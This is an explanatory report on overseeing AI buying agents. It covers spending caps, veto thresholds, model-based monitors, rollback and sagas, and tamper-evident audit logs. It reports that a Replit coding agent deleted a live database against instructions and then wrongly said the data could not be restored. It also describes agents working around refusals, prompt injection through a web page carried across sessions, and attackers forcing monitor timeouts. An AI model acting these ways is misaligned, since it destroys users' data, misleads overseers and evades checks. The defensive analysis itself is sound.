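A spending cap is a safety property, but the governor needs a memory to enforce it. Suppose the retailer allows $10,000 a day with each supplier, and the buying agent places 25 orders of $500. A governor that compares each order with the cap sees $500 against $10,000 and passes all 25, for a total of $12,500. A governor with memory keeps the day's total so far, s, and allows a new order of value v only if

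s + v ≤ 10,000

The governor approves 20 orders and refuses the 21st. The same rule stops the repeated kettle orders, because the first $8,000 order fits under the cap but the second would bring the total to $16,000, which is over it.

Many current systems keep less history than this. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reviews several rule-based guardrails, including NeMo Guardrails and AgentSpec, and finds that they apply handwritten rules without modeling how far the task has progressed. By contrast, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that issues a tool call only if the whole trace, including that call, complies with the constraints. Otherwise it prompts the model again, and after a set number of failures it returns an error.

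The memory can be small, in this case one number per supplier per day. Ray's version of the cap takes the date from a trusted clock, since an agent that could choose the date could reset the total. The governor must also reserve the money as it approves each order, or two orders that arrive together could both be approved against the same old total. A cap per supplier doesn't stop an agent from spreading its spending over ten suppliers.

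If a refund for a cancelled order reduces the total, the counter can go down as well as up. The governor can still check each order easily, but Ray proves that once a rule language allows two such counters, with tests for zero, no software can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Ray also describes a restricted language for which software can always determine this. Its counters only increase, and each test compares one counter with a fixed limit. An action can change a supplier's counters only if it names that supplier, and separate rules cannot depend on one another's state. A daily cap per supplier fits these restrictions as long as refunds don't reduce the total, so the retailer can check such a cap for mistakes before relying on it.

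### The veto threshold

When a model scores an order for risk, someone still has to choose the score at which the governor refuses. Let p be the probability that the order is harmful, L the loss if a harmful order passes, and B the loss if the governor blocks a good one. Allowing the order costs pL on average, and vetoing it costs (1 − p)B. The governor should veto when

pL > (1 − p)B

Adding pB to both sides gives p(L + B) > B, so the governor should veto when

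p > B / (B + L)

If blocking a correct order costs the retailer $10 in delay and letting a mistaken one through costs $990 in freight and returns, the governor should block any order whose chance of being a mistake is above 10/(10 + 990), or 1 percent. If a mistake costs only $90, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

A 1 percent threshold means most vetoed orders will be harmless. Suppose one order in 1,000 is harmful, and a model flags 90 percent of the harmful orders and 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it flags 90 harmful ones and 4,995 good ones. A flagged order therefore has a 1.8 percent chance of being harmful. This is above the threshold, so the governor is right to veto it, but about 98 in 100 of these vetoes will block a good order, which will probably infuriate users.

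The formula leaves out what happens after the verdict, but an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something worse. Ray derives a more general rule that includes expected future costs. If these are higher by G after blocking than after allowing, the threshold becomes (B + G)/(B + L). With G at $5, the retailer should veto at 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

Ray observed this effect by running the same 389 tasks with and without a governor that used a small language model. In 34 tasks an attack succeeded only without the governor, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. A test on recorded actions would have missed those 5 because the agent in a recording never reacts to a refusal.

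The governor can also escalate an action to a person. Suppose a review costs c and the reviewer is always right. Escalating is cheaper than allowing when p is above c/L, and cheaper than vetoing when p is below 1 − c/B. If a review costs $2, the governor should allow orders with p below 0.2 percent, escalate those between 0.2 and 80 percent, and veto the rest. The flagged orders at 1.8 percent would go to a person.

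Real reviewers miss things. If a reviewer catches a share r of harmful orders and never blocks a good one, escalation costs c + p(1 − r)L. The range in which it is the cheapest choice shrinks quickly:

| Share of harmful orders the reviewer catches | Allow | Escalate | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | p below 0.2% | 0.2% to 80% | above 80% |
| 90 percent | p below 0.2% | 0.2% to 7.3% | above 7.3% |
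| 50 percent | p below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1.6% | above 1.6% |
| 13.6 percent | p below 1% | never | above 1% |

The last row uses the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment. With these losses, a $2 review is worth paying for only if the reviewer catches at least 20 percent of harmful orders. The exact figure depends on invented costs, but sending doubtful cases to a person still seems cautious only if the person actually checks them.

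### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

Supporters value fixed rules because the same order in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, and an engineer can find the line of code that produced it. Reddy and colleagues tested four such rules on a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78 percent of the agent's failures, the booking ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

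The four rules raised the success rate of an agent using an inexpensive older model from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a larger repeat of the test gave almost the same gain. With a stronger model, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. The rules helped little in a retail setting where the tools already enforced their own conditions.

Nearly all of the benefit came from one rule, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another rule was right only 5 percent of the time. A fixed rule can therefore be consistent and still usually be wrong, though its consistency made the fault easy to find and measure.

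One argument for using a model to judge actions is that some rules can't be written down exactly. Ray gives the example of a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. Software can check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal data takes interpretation. A model could also use context, such as a sales plan, to tell whether an order for 800 kettles is a mistake, as it may be in March, or sensible, as it may be in November.

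Ray also tested whether models' risk ratings depend on where an instruction comes from, using 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In one version the user had given the instruction, and in the other it came from text that a tool had returned, which an attacker could have planted. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the second, unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1 percent, and one with half a billion did no better than chance. A rule that looks only at the call would score 50 percent, because the calls in each pair are identical. Where the harness reliably tracks and labels the source of each instruction, a rule could check the label instead.

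A governor that uses judgement can raise false alarms. In a live test of 949 runs, one of Ray's model-based governors cut successful attacks from 4.7 to 0.4 percent, but it blocked 78 percent of all calls, and the agent's success at its real tasks fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. A more lenient governor blocked 12 percent of calls and barely affected the agent's work, but successful attacks fell only to 3.2 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The governors were small models guarding a weak agent, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best current systems.

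*Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that rule-based monitors improve safety in practice but guarantee it only for the next step or a short stretch of steps. It also finds that verification with the help of a language model scales more easily but offers no formal guarantee.

Most of this dispute goes away once a governor uses both rules and a model. Rules can settle the clear cases, a model can judge the rest, and a person can review the few orders still in doubt. Two coding tools already use model review, Claude Code in its auto mode and Codex in its Auto-review feature. A model should be able to refuse an order that the rules permit, but not to lift a hard limit such as the daily cap, since a persuasive agent might talk it into doing so. For softer rules with many false alarms, like the airline rule that was right 5 percent of the time, it may make sense to let the model clear an order that the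 rule has flagged.

Layers reduce misses only if they fail on different orders. Suppose the rules miss 30 percent of harmful orders and the model misses 10 percent, and either can veto. If their mistakes are unrelated, 3 percent get past both. If the model misses only orders that the rules also miss, 10 percent get through, the same as with the model alone. False alarms also add up. If the rules wrongly block 2 percent of good orders and the model 5 percent, together they block between 5 and 7 percent.

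### Latency, cost and timeouts

Rules are fast enough to run on every action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* reports an average of 0.35 milliseconds per decision, with 99 percent of decisions taking no more than 0.72 milliseconds. Model review is much slower, taking several seconds per message in Gosmar and Dahl's laptop prototype. At three seconds per check, it adds two minutes to a 40-step task, while having a person review every step adds 20 minutes.

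The cost per check is usually easier to accept. In the earlier example, with one harmful order in 1,000, allowing everything costs the retailer an average of 99 cents per order. Model review with a veto on flagged orders reduces this to about 60 cents, so a check is worthwhile if it costs less than about 39 cents. A check that reads 5,000 tokens at $2 per million costs one cent. Checking all 6,000 hourly actions of the retailer's 200 agents would then cost $60 an hour, or $6 if rules settle nine actions in ten. Even a one-cent check may not be worthwhile for low-stakes actions, such as reading a stock figure.

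Sooner or later, a check will crash or take too long. A governor that fails closed then blocks the action until the check works again, while one that fails open allows it. Reddy and colleagues built gates that fail open. If a gate's code produces an error, the harness records it and runs the call anyway. They chose this so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block valid calls, which is reasonable on a benchmark, where a wrong booking harms nobody.

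For live orders, the veto threshold can guide whether the governor fails open or closed when the model returns no result. About 0.1 percent of orders are harmful, which is below the 1 percent threshold for an ordinary kettle order, so failing open is cheaper. If wrongly allowing an order would cost $99,990, the threshold drops to 0.01 percent and the governor should fail closed. But this calculation assumes that failures happen at random. An attacker who can make the check time out, perhaps with an enormous message, will do so for the orders that should be blocked. The retailer should therefore fail closed wherever outsiders can influence the governor's input, and fail open only for actions that are cheap to reverse.

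## How does rollback work, and what cannot be undone?

The retailer in the kettle example can roll its own files and databases back to an earlier state if it kept copies or a record of the changes. It cannot roll back the supplier's order book or recall a truck that has left. It needs a compensating action for those, such as a cancellation or a refund, and the other company may refuse.

Suppose the retailer has set no spending cap, and the buying agent develops a fault. It places 20 wrong orders a minute, each for 10 kettles at $20 apiece, and the auditor notices after 15 minutes. By then there are 300 wrong orders for 3,000 kettles, worth $60,000. The governor should stop the agent before reversing any orders. If the agent is stopped and the retailer can cancel 30 orders a minute, clearing all 300 takes ten minutes. If the agent keeps ordering, the backlog shrinks by only 10 orders a minute,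 and the cleanup takes half an hour and 900 cancellations.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. To restore the system, software replaces its current state with the copy. Nobody has to work out what the agent did first, which is useful after a confusing failure.

But restoring a snapshot also discards every other change made since it was taken. If the retailer returns its order database to the moment before the fault, it loses 15 minutes of correct orders from its other agents. The supplier would still have all 300 wrong orders, and the retailer would have no record of the 3,000 kettles on their way, which is arguably worse than before.

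Snapshots work best when the damage is confined to one database. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit, a company that builds and hosts programming tools, had deleted his live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but when he tried Replit's rollback feature, it did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would separate development databases from live ones. An agent that has caused damage is a poor source on whether the damage is permanent, so operators should test the restore procedure beforehand and keep the copies where the agent cannot delete them.

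The agent also has its own state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context and beliefs, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which software can reverse only in part. If the retailer restores the database but not the context, the buying agent still has 300 confirmations in its context, so it may not order the kettles the shop needs. If the retailer wipes the context too, the agent may make the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together but keeps a memory of the earlier attempts.

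### Undoing from a log

A log records each change in enough detail to reverse it. Software can use the log to remove the 300 wrong orders, usually starting with the latest, and leave the correct ones alone.

The simplest log stores the old value of whatever changed, so that software can write it back. This fails when several agents change the same value. Suppose the retailer has 500 kettles on order. A wrong order raises the figure to 510, and another agent's correct order for 40 raises it to 550. Writing back the old value of 500 would erase the correct order too. Subtracting 10 gives the correct figure of 540, so the log should record the operation as well as the old value.

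Even a good log doesn't fix decisions that other agents made after reading the wrong figure. A pricing agent that saw 3,500 kettles on order may have cut the price to clear space, and customers may already have bought at that price.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of these methods to language-model agents. For files, the system used Git, a version-control program that keeps earlier versions. For other actions, it looked up the reverse action in a table or asked a language model to write one. Finding the reverse is harder than it sounds. Deleting a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, reverses sending it, but the delete call must also specify how many messages to remove. For files and databases, GoEX could first test a proposed reversal on a small copy.

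Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the model's first attempt to reverse an action is not guaranteed to work. They accept one failure for each new kind of action, because the table then records whether the reversal worked. That seems acceptable for chat messages but not for large payments. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the actions it lists. The paper presents a design and gives no test scores.

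### Holding actions in a staging period

Staging means that software holds a finished action in a queue for a while before it becomes final. Until then, undoing the action only requires deleting it from the queue. If the retailer holds every order for 20 minutes, all 300 wrong orders are still in the queue when the auditor notices them. With a 10-minute hold, the orders from the first five minutes have already gone out:

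orders released = 20 per minute × (15 − 10) minutes = 100

GoEX can stage database changes by keeping a transaction open until the user commits it. This guarantees a clean undo, but other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. Patil and colleagues also suggest that outside services should offer agents a "dry run", which shows what a call would do without executing it.

A 20-minute hold also delays good orders, so staging suits routine restocking better than urgent bookings. Staging helps only if an overseer checks the queue during the hold.

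### Compensating actions and sagas

Once an order has reached the supplier, the retailer can only offset it with a new action. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published a method for this in 1987, in a database paper called "Sagas". A saga splits a long task into steps, each of which becomes final immediately and has a compensating action prepared in advance. As Chang and Geng (2025) explain in *SagaLLM*, if step j fails, the compensating actions run in reverse order, from step j − 1 back to step 1. In pseudocode:

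```
completed = empty list
for each step in the plan:
    try step.action
    if it fails:
        for each earlier step in completed, latest first:
            run earlier_step.compensation
        stop and report
    add step to completed
```

For the kettles, the steps might be to place the order, book a truck and pay a deposit. If the deposit fails, the saga releases the truck and then cancels the order. It works in reverse because the booking depends on the order. If the retailer cancelled the order first and the program then crashed, the carrier would still hold space for kettles that nobody is sending.

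A saga rarely puts everything back as it was. In Chang and Geng's travel example, cancelling a flight may incur a fee. The compensating action can also fail, for instance because the carrier's booking system is down. The short version above doesn't cover this case, where a working system has to keep trying or escalate to a person.

Sagas also give up isolation, which databases normally provide to hide unfinished work from other users. A supplier will not lock its order book for hours while another company looks for a truck. So each step is visible as soon as it happens, and other agents can act on it before the saga fails.

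### How one reversal leads to others

By the time the retailer starts cancelling, the supplier's and carrier's agents have acted on many of the 300 orders. The numbers below are illustrative.

| State of the orders | Number | What a reversal takes | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | 180 | The supplier cancels | None |
| Truck booked | 90 | The carrier releases the space, then the supplier cancels | $15 each, $1,350 in total |
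| Shipped and paid for | 30 | The carrier brings the kettles back, then the supplier refunds $6,000 | $60 each, $1,800 in total |

If everyone cooperates, the retailer gets out of a $60,000 mistake for $3,150. But the orders had other effects. When 3,000 kettles left its available stock, the selling agent ordered replacements from a factory. The booking agent gave the kettles space that a furniture maker wanted, and the furniture maker went to another carrier.

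If the supplier accepts the cancellations, it will want to cancel its own order with the factory. The factory may refuse, because it may already have bought the steel, and it has no contract with the retailer and no reason to care about a fault in the retailer's agent. The supplier would then have good reason to refuse the retailer. The carrier loses out either way, because the furniture maker is not coming back.

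A program can work out the order of reversals only for actions it knows about. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) gives a procedure that builds a graph from a log of completed actions and compensates dependent actions before the ones they depend on. This would work well for the retailer's own orders and payments, but it would miss the supplier's order to the factory, which is not in the retailer's log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats rollback across agents as an open problem even when they share a runtime, because reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others if their actions interleave.

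The supplier can also make a fair case for refusing a rollback, since the buying agent used valid credentials and the supplier confirmed the orders in good faith and spent money because of them. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect online merchants to resist rollbacks because rollbacks make demand harder to predict. They suggest that governments could intervene if the benefits are large enough, and note that US law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

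The companies could instead agree on terms in advance. Chan and colleagues describe two users who agree that their agents' deal is void if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other. That clause wouldn't cover the kettles, because the retailer itself was at fault, but a similar one could set a cancellation window and a fee.

Chan and colleagues also worry that free reversals would give developers and users less reason to supervise their agents, and would leave whoever runs the rollback system to bear the cost. A fee helps with this, and they suggest insurance premiums or deductibles to keep some of the cost with the user. A retailer that pays $3,150 for 15 minutes of its agent's mistakes will probably look into what went wrong.

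### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Whether a governor can rely on any of these techniques depends on the action. Both *Task-State Governance* (2026) and Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, use three classes:

| Class | Examples | What an overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An unsent draft, an order still in staging, a file with a saved earlier version | Restore the earlier state |
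| Compensable | A confirmed order, a mistaken notice to a customer | Cancel, refund or send a correction |
| Irreversible | Disclosed data, physical harm, a settled payment | Prevent it, or limit the damage |

Disclosing data cannot be undone because nobody can make the recipient forget it. If the buying agent reveals the retailer's maximum price, the supplier can delete the message, but its selling agent may already have used the figure in a quote. Chan and colleagues write that physical harm, such as an injury caused by a robot, can only be prevented or remedied by means other than rollback, such as financial compensation.

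*Task-State Governance* counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible because the original transfer stays on the books. An honest supplier can still send the money back in a new payment, which a thief won't do. Whether a transfer is compensable or irreversible therefore depends on who received it, so a governor should be more careful with payments to unfamiliar recipients.

An action can also change class over time. A kettle order is reversible while it waits in the retailer's queue and compensable once the supplier confirms it. After the truck leaves, nobody can recover the fuel or the driver's time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* assigns classes when people write the policy, adds a class for partially compensable actions, and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable ones. To handle orders, the policy needs to include the time limit as well as the type of action.

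Wrongly classifying an action as reversible is dangerous because people take more risks when they believe they can undo a mistake. Before a rollback, the design in *Task-State Governance* therefore shows the user which steps the software would restore and which effects would remain.

### When to check first and when to undo later

A governor can check an action before it takes effect, or let it go ahead and reverse it if the check finds a problem. Suppose the same check catches a harmful action either way, but waiting for the result costs D in delay. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if nobody reverses it, R the cost of a successful reversal, and q the probability that a reversal succeeds. Leaving false alarms aside, acting first costs on average

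p × (qR + (1 − q)L)

The governor should check first when this is greater than D, which means when

p > D / (qR + (1 − q)L)

Suppose waiting costs 50 cents, an unreversed mistake costs $990, and a reversal costs $15 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. The expression in brackets is then $63.75, and the governor should check first only if the chance of harm is above 0.78 percent. If nobody can reverse the action, q is zero and the threshold drops to 0.05 percent. An order with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong can therefore go out immediately if it is reversible, but should wait for a check if it isn't.

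This decides only the timing of the check, while the veto threshold from the previous section decides what to do with the result.

The formula is too optimistic about repeated faults, because q is not constant. A supplier that cancels one order without complaint may well refuse to cancel 300. The retailer can protect itself by limiting how many unchecked orders are outstanding. With a limit of 20, the faulty buying agent would have had to stop after one minute.

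### What tests of undo have found

Few systems have an undo mechanism to test. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could reverse an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

SagaLLM adds sagas to a group of language-model agents. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four planning problems. In one, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner when a flight is delayed. Claude 3.7, working alone, made a new plan that left the oven unattended and served dinner half an hour late, although its instructions ruled out both. SagaLLM stores everyone's situation and the constraints outside the model, returns to the last saved state and plans again from there. Chang and Geng report that this kept plans more consistent. But revising a timetable is much easier than getting money back from a supplier,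 so the results are little evidence of how well SagaLLM would handle refunds.

*STRATUS*, a 2025 system from the University of Illinois, IBM Research and Tsinghua University, uses agents for a more realistic problem, diagnosing and repairing faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS makes each repair a short transaction with a checkpoint, and an "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of the actions taken. The system then uses a measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the repair. If the repair made the fault worse, the Undo Agent reverses it and the system can try something else.

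According to a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy site, *STRATUS* outperformed the best earlier agents by at least 1.5 times on benchmark suites. Its developers consider undo-and-retry key to solving the harder problems, although the 1.5 figure is for the whole system, not undo alone. Cloud repair is also a favourable setting for undo, because one operator controls most of what the agents change. *POLAR* criticises both SagaLLM and STRATUS because an overseer can audit the rollback only after it has run. It would be better to know whether an action can be undone before ordering it.

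UndoBench tests a more basic problem, in which a service carries out a request but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent cannot tell whether to try again. This can happen during reversals too. An agent whose refund request times out may pay the refund twice. Sah and colleagues used 12 tasks on simulated services, including payments, databases and cloud computing, and ran each one with and without the fault.

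Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of runs when no confirmation went missing. When one did, they recovered in only 46.7 percent of the runs they could otherwise complete. With simple retries, 53.3 percent of all trials ended in a duplicate, such as a second charge. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2 percent of runs when no confirmation went missing. With simple retries, they recovered in only 21.5 percent when one did, about half the small models' rate with the same method.

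The most effective remedy was to have every service support idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label for the intended action that is sent with each request, and a service ignores any request whose key it has already handled. The commercial models recovered in 33.2 percent of cases when only some services supported keys, and in 97.2 percent, with no duplicates, when all of them did. Keys could also have stopped the repeated orders for 400 kettles, because the supplier would have ignored the second, third and fourth. The software has to derive the key from the task, as UndoBench did, because an agent that believes its purchase failed might well choose a new key.

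On four tasks where a fault interrupted a change with several parts, the commercial models never recovered by retrying, with or without keys on each call. Checking the state of the service before retrying raised recovery to 25.9 percent, but all of the recoveries were on one cloud task. In a Git task, a leftover lock file blocked the repair. An agent therefore needs both a way to see a half-finished change and permission to repair it.

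Twelve tasks is a small sample, and the services were simulated, with only one fault at a time. Sah and colleagues also did not test faults that occur during a compensating action, which a retailer could easily encounter while reversing 300 orders.

### Can kill switches and rollbacks control agents?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that two traditional controls, kill switches and rollbacks, may fail with AI agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when events specified in advance occur, but agents often work in situations that nobody anticipated. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The paper therefore criticizes Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, for relying on the naive assumption that people can halt an agent and reverse what it did.

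Their point about kill switches is right for triggers that describe a particular failure, but a trigger can also measure effects. The retailer can set a $10,000 daily cap without foreseeing why the buying agent might go wrong. That cap would have stopped the agent after 50 orders, two and a half minutes into the fault. But it would not stop an agent from leaking the retailer's maximum price. Stopping an agent can also leave work half done, with an order placed and no truck booked, so the retailer needs compensating actions ready for that as well.

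No technique can recover disclosed data or undo an injury. Staging avoids this problem for actions that can wait, because nothing has changed until the action leaves the queue. For other actions, the retailer has to limit in advance what the agent can do. Patil and colleagues call this "damage confinement" and give the example of an agent that may read email but not send it. Similarly, a buying agent cannot leak customer records if it has no access to them.

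Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that oversight can be expensive enough to defeat the purpose of using agents. This is a good reason to apply the strictest controls only to irreversible actions. A buying agent that waits for a person's approval only before paying a new supplier might lose a few minutes a week.

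## How does an auditor find trouble in records of behaviour and transactions?

An auditor can check records against rules, match requests with their effects, look for unusual behaviour, or have a language model read a trace and judge it against a policy. Each method needs a record that the audited agent could not have falsified. Most can raise far more false alarms than true alarms, because most of what agents do is harmless.

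### What an auditor reads

In the kettle example, the auditor can read the buying agent's tool calls, its messages to other agents, the reasoning its model writes before acting, the order book, and the changes in the retailer's stock database. It matters who wrote each record, because when the buying agent misread "no truck available" as a failed purchase, its messages and reasoning would have repeated the mistake. The order book would still have shown a confirmed order, because the supplier's confirmation does not depend on how the buying agent read a later reply.

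*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight things to record about each action: the action the model proposed, the policy checks and their verdicts, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent drew on, the version of the software, and the agent that delegated the task. Storage is rarely an obstacle. At the 512 bytes per event measured in the paper, the retailer's 6,000 actions an hour would need about 74 megabytes a day, plus space for any documents it keeps in full.

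Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search returned 79 entries, while a search by field returned only that check. They designed both the failure and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in a real investigation.

A missing field can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results of checking a rule against a record: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or nobody can tell. If the retailer requires approval for orders above $5,000 but its log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the $8,000 kettle order was approved, however many entries the log has.

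The log should also include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log held only the final email, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had worked around a refusal.

### What makes a record trustworthy

Software outside the agent should write the record, so that the agent cannot leave out an action or describe it too favourably. A recorder that sits between the agent and its tools does this, but like a governor it misses any action that goes around it. The retailer therefore needs to compare the record with an independent source, such as the supplier's invoices.

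The record must also keep events in order and reveal gaps. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, explain that ordinary monitoring software tolerates some data loss, so a missing entry may mean that nothing happened, that the software skipped it, or that the agent stopped running. Their proposed protocol numbers every state change that a sender reports, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that an entry is missing. In measurements from *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), 9.66 percent of audit records silently disappeared when two programs wrote to the log at the same time, and 31.32 percent when eight did.

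Each log entry needs an identity that the agent cannot choose for itself. Gosmar and colleagues distinguish a record of who claimed to act from a record of who was observed acting. If the log copies the sender's name from the message, a compromised booking agent can pose as the buying agent. The log should take the name from the credential that the governor checked.

A hash chain makes later changes to records easy to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes 400 kettles to 40 in entry 17, the hash of entry 17 no longer matches the copy stored in entry 18.

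When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log at ten positions, the hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry held its hash. Adding a combined fingerprint for each batch of entries made that edit detectable too. Whoever controls the recorder can still write a second, internally consistent history, so the full system publishes the fingerprints on a public blockchain, where anyone can compare them with the log. For a company's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

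None of this proves that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. An attacker who has taken over the machine can log false entries with valid hashes.

### Rule checks

An auditor can apply the same rules as a governor, but it can also check what happened after an action. If the supplier has five days to deliver, an auditor can report on the sixth day that the kettles have not arrived. An auditor can also apply rules to many actions together. A rule against ordering the same item twice in a day, unless stock has sold in between, would catch the repeated kettle orders.

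Error rates for such rules are hard to estimate. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, rule-based software that checks tool calls before they run and writes a signed, hash-chained log. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.6 percent, which is 4,000 to 26,000 false alarms per million harmless calls. Because the attacks were hand-picked, blocking all of them is weak evidence that Aegis would block attacks nobody has thought of yet.

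### Reconciling requests with their effects

An auditor can check requests against their effects, much as accountants reconcile a company's books with its bank statements. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) gives a procedure for auditing a registry that decides which agents may contact one another. The procedure is meant for the registry rather than the agents, but its steps also suit orders.

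The auditor needs two trustworthy logs, one of requests and responses and one of changes to the database. Every request carries a unique identifier that reappears on the change it causes. The auditor also keeps its own model of what the database should contain, and works through the requests in order:

1. For each successful request, scan forward in the database log for a change with the same identifier. Flag any changes passed over on the way, because no request produced them. If no match appears within a waiting window W, flag the request as suppressed.
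2. Compare the matching change with what the request asked for.
3. Check the decision against the model of the database. An allowed request must have met the conditions, and a refused one must have failed at least one.
4. Apply the change to the model and go on to the next request.

Applied to the retailer's orders, the procedure could produce these findings:

| Identifier | Request log | Order database | Finding |
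|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 400 kettles, accepted | 400 kettles | Match |
| A2 | 40 toasters, accepted | 400 toasters | Altered order |
| A3 | 60 kettles, accepted | Nothing within the window | Suppressed order |
| A4 | No request | 25 kettles | Order that nobody requested |
| A5 | 20 kettles, refused because the supplier is blocked | The supplier is not on the blocked list | Wrong refusal |

A short window raises false alarms about changes that are still on their way, and a long one delays the discovery of real problems. Laws and colleagues model the delay with a log-normal distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are much longer. If F(W) is the share of delays shorter than W, the false-alarm rate is

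FP(W) = 1 − F(W)

Suppose half of all changes arrive within 50 milliseconds and the logarithm of the delay has a standard deviation of 0.3. A 100-millisecond window then gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, and a 150-millisecond window reduces it to about 0.013 percent.

For a registry on the US east coast with its database on the west coast, Laws and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds, which they expected to "effectively eliminate" false positives. They based this expectation on a model of network delays, and it covers only alarms about late entries. In a one-minute test with a registry that corrupted requests at random, the procedure detected every corruption after a brief delay. The registry kept about 95 percent of its normal throughput.

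Between companies, the window might be days, because the retailer has to match an order with a delivery. Both companies' logs must also describe the order consistently, but according to *AI Identity* (2026), no single standard for such logs is widely adopted yet.

Reconciliation does not catch mistaken requests that the system carries out correctly. Each of the four repeated kettle orders matches a request, so an auditor who only reconciled orders with requests would find nothing wrong. To catch the repeats, the auditor would also have to compare the orders with the number of kettles the retailer needs.

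### Looking for unusual behaviour

Statistical detection doesn't need a rule for each fault. The auditor learns from past records what is normal and flags whatever falls far outside it. A common measure is the z-score:

z = (today's value − usual average) / standard deviation

Suppose the buying agent spends an average of $2,000 a day on kettles, with a standard deviation of $3,000. A day with one $8,000 order scores 2, which is unremarkable, but a day with four such orders scores 10.

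An auditor that watches many measures will raise some false alarms by chance. With ten measures for each of 200 agents, it has 2,000 readings a day. If the readings follow a bell curve, about five a day will lie more than three standard deviations from the average even when nothing is wrong. Real spending has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the retailer should expect more than five. A big order before the November sales would probably cause one of these false alarms.

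Some faults are easy to detect this way. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of 120 agent traces that found loops of repeated actions to be a recurring problem, and software can detect these by counting repetitions. It is also easy to detect when an agent goes silent. In the protocol from Gosmar and colleagues, each agent declares how often it will send a signal, and the server marks it unreachable when the signals stop.

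Slow changes are harder to detect. If the buying agent pays 1 percent more each week, no week looks unusual compared with the last, and the learned average rises along with the price. Comparing agents' current behaviour with their behaviour in a fixed earlier period helps. But if an agent has leaked the retailer's maximum price since its first day, the auditor has learned to treat the leak as normal.

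### Asking a language model to judge a trace

A language model can apply a policy written in plain language and notice faults in the meaning of messages. The simplest method is to give it the policy and the whole trace and ask which step broke the policy. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) breaks the work into narrower questions. It first estimates which earlier events each step relied on, then checks whether the agent used them faithfully, misread them, accepted them without checking, passed on an existing error or repaired one.

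In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. Another agent then misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ends up in the final answer. The buying agent misread the booking agent's reply in much the same way.

Guo and colleagues found that checking more handoffs between events did not always help. On three sets of traces, their method matched or beat an exhaustive check while examining only 13 to 23 percent as many handoffs. Judging all 1,228 traces in the study cost an estimated $1.90, so a company could afford to use such a judge widely.

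The judge still needs the right records, which may span several sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page containing a hidden instruction. The page is so long that the harness shortens the agent's context and drops one of the user's constraints. The agent saves text from the page to its memory, retrieves it in a later session and takes a prohibited action. A judge that reads only the later session cannot trace the problem to the web page unless the memory entry records where its text came from. A judge may also miss the same problems as the agent it audits, especially if both use the same model.

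### Why most alarms can be false

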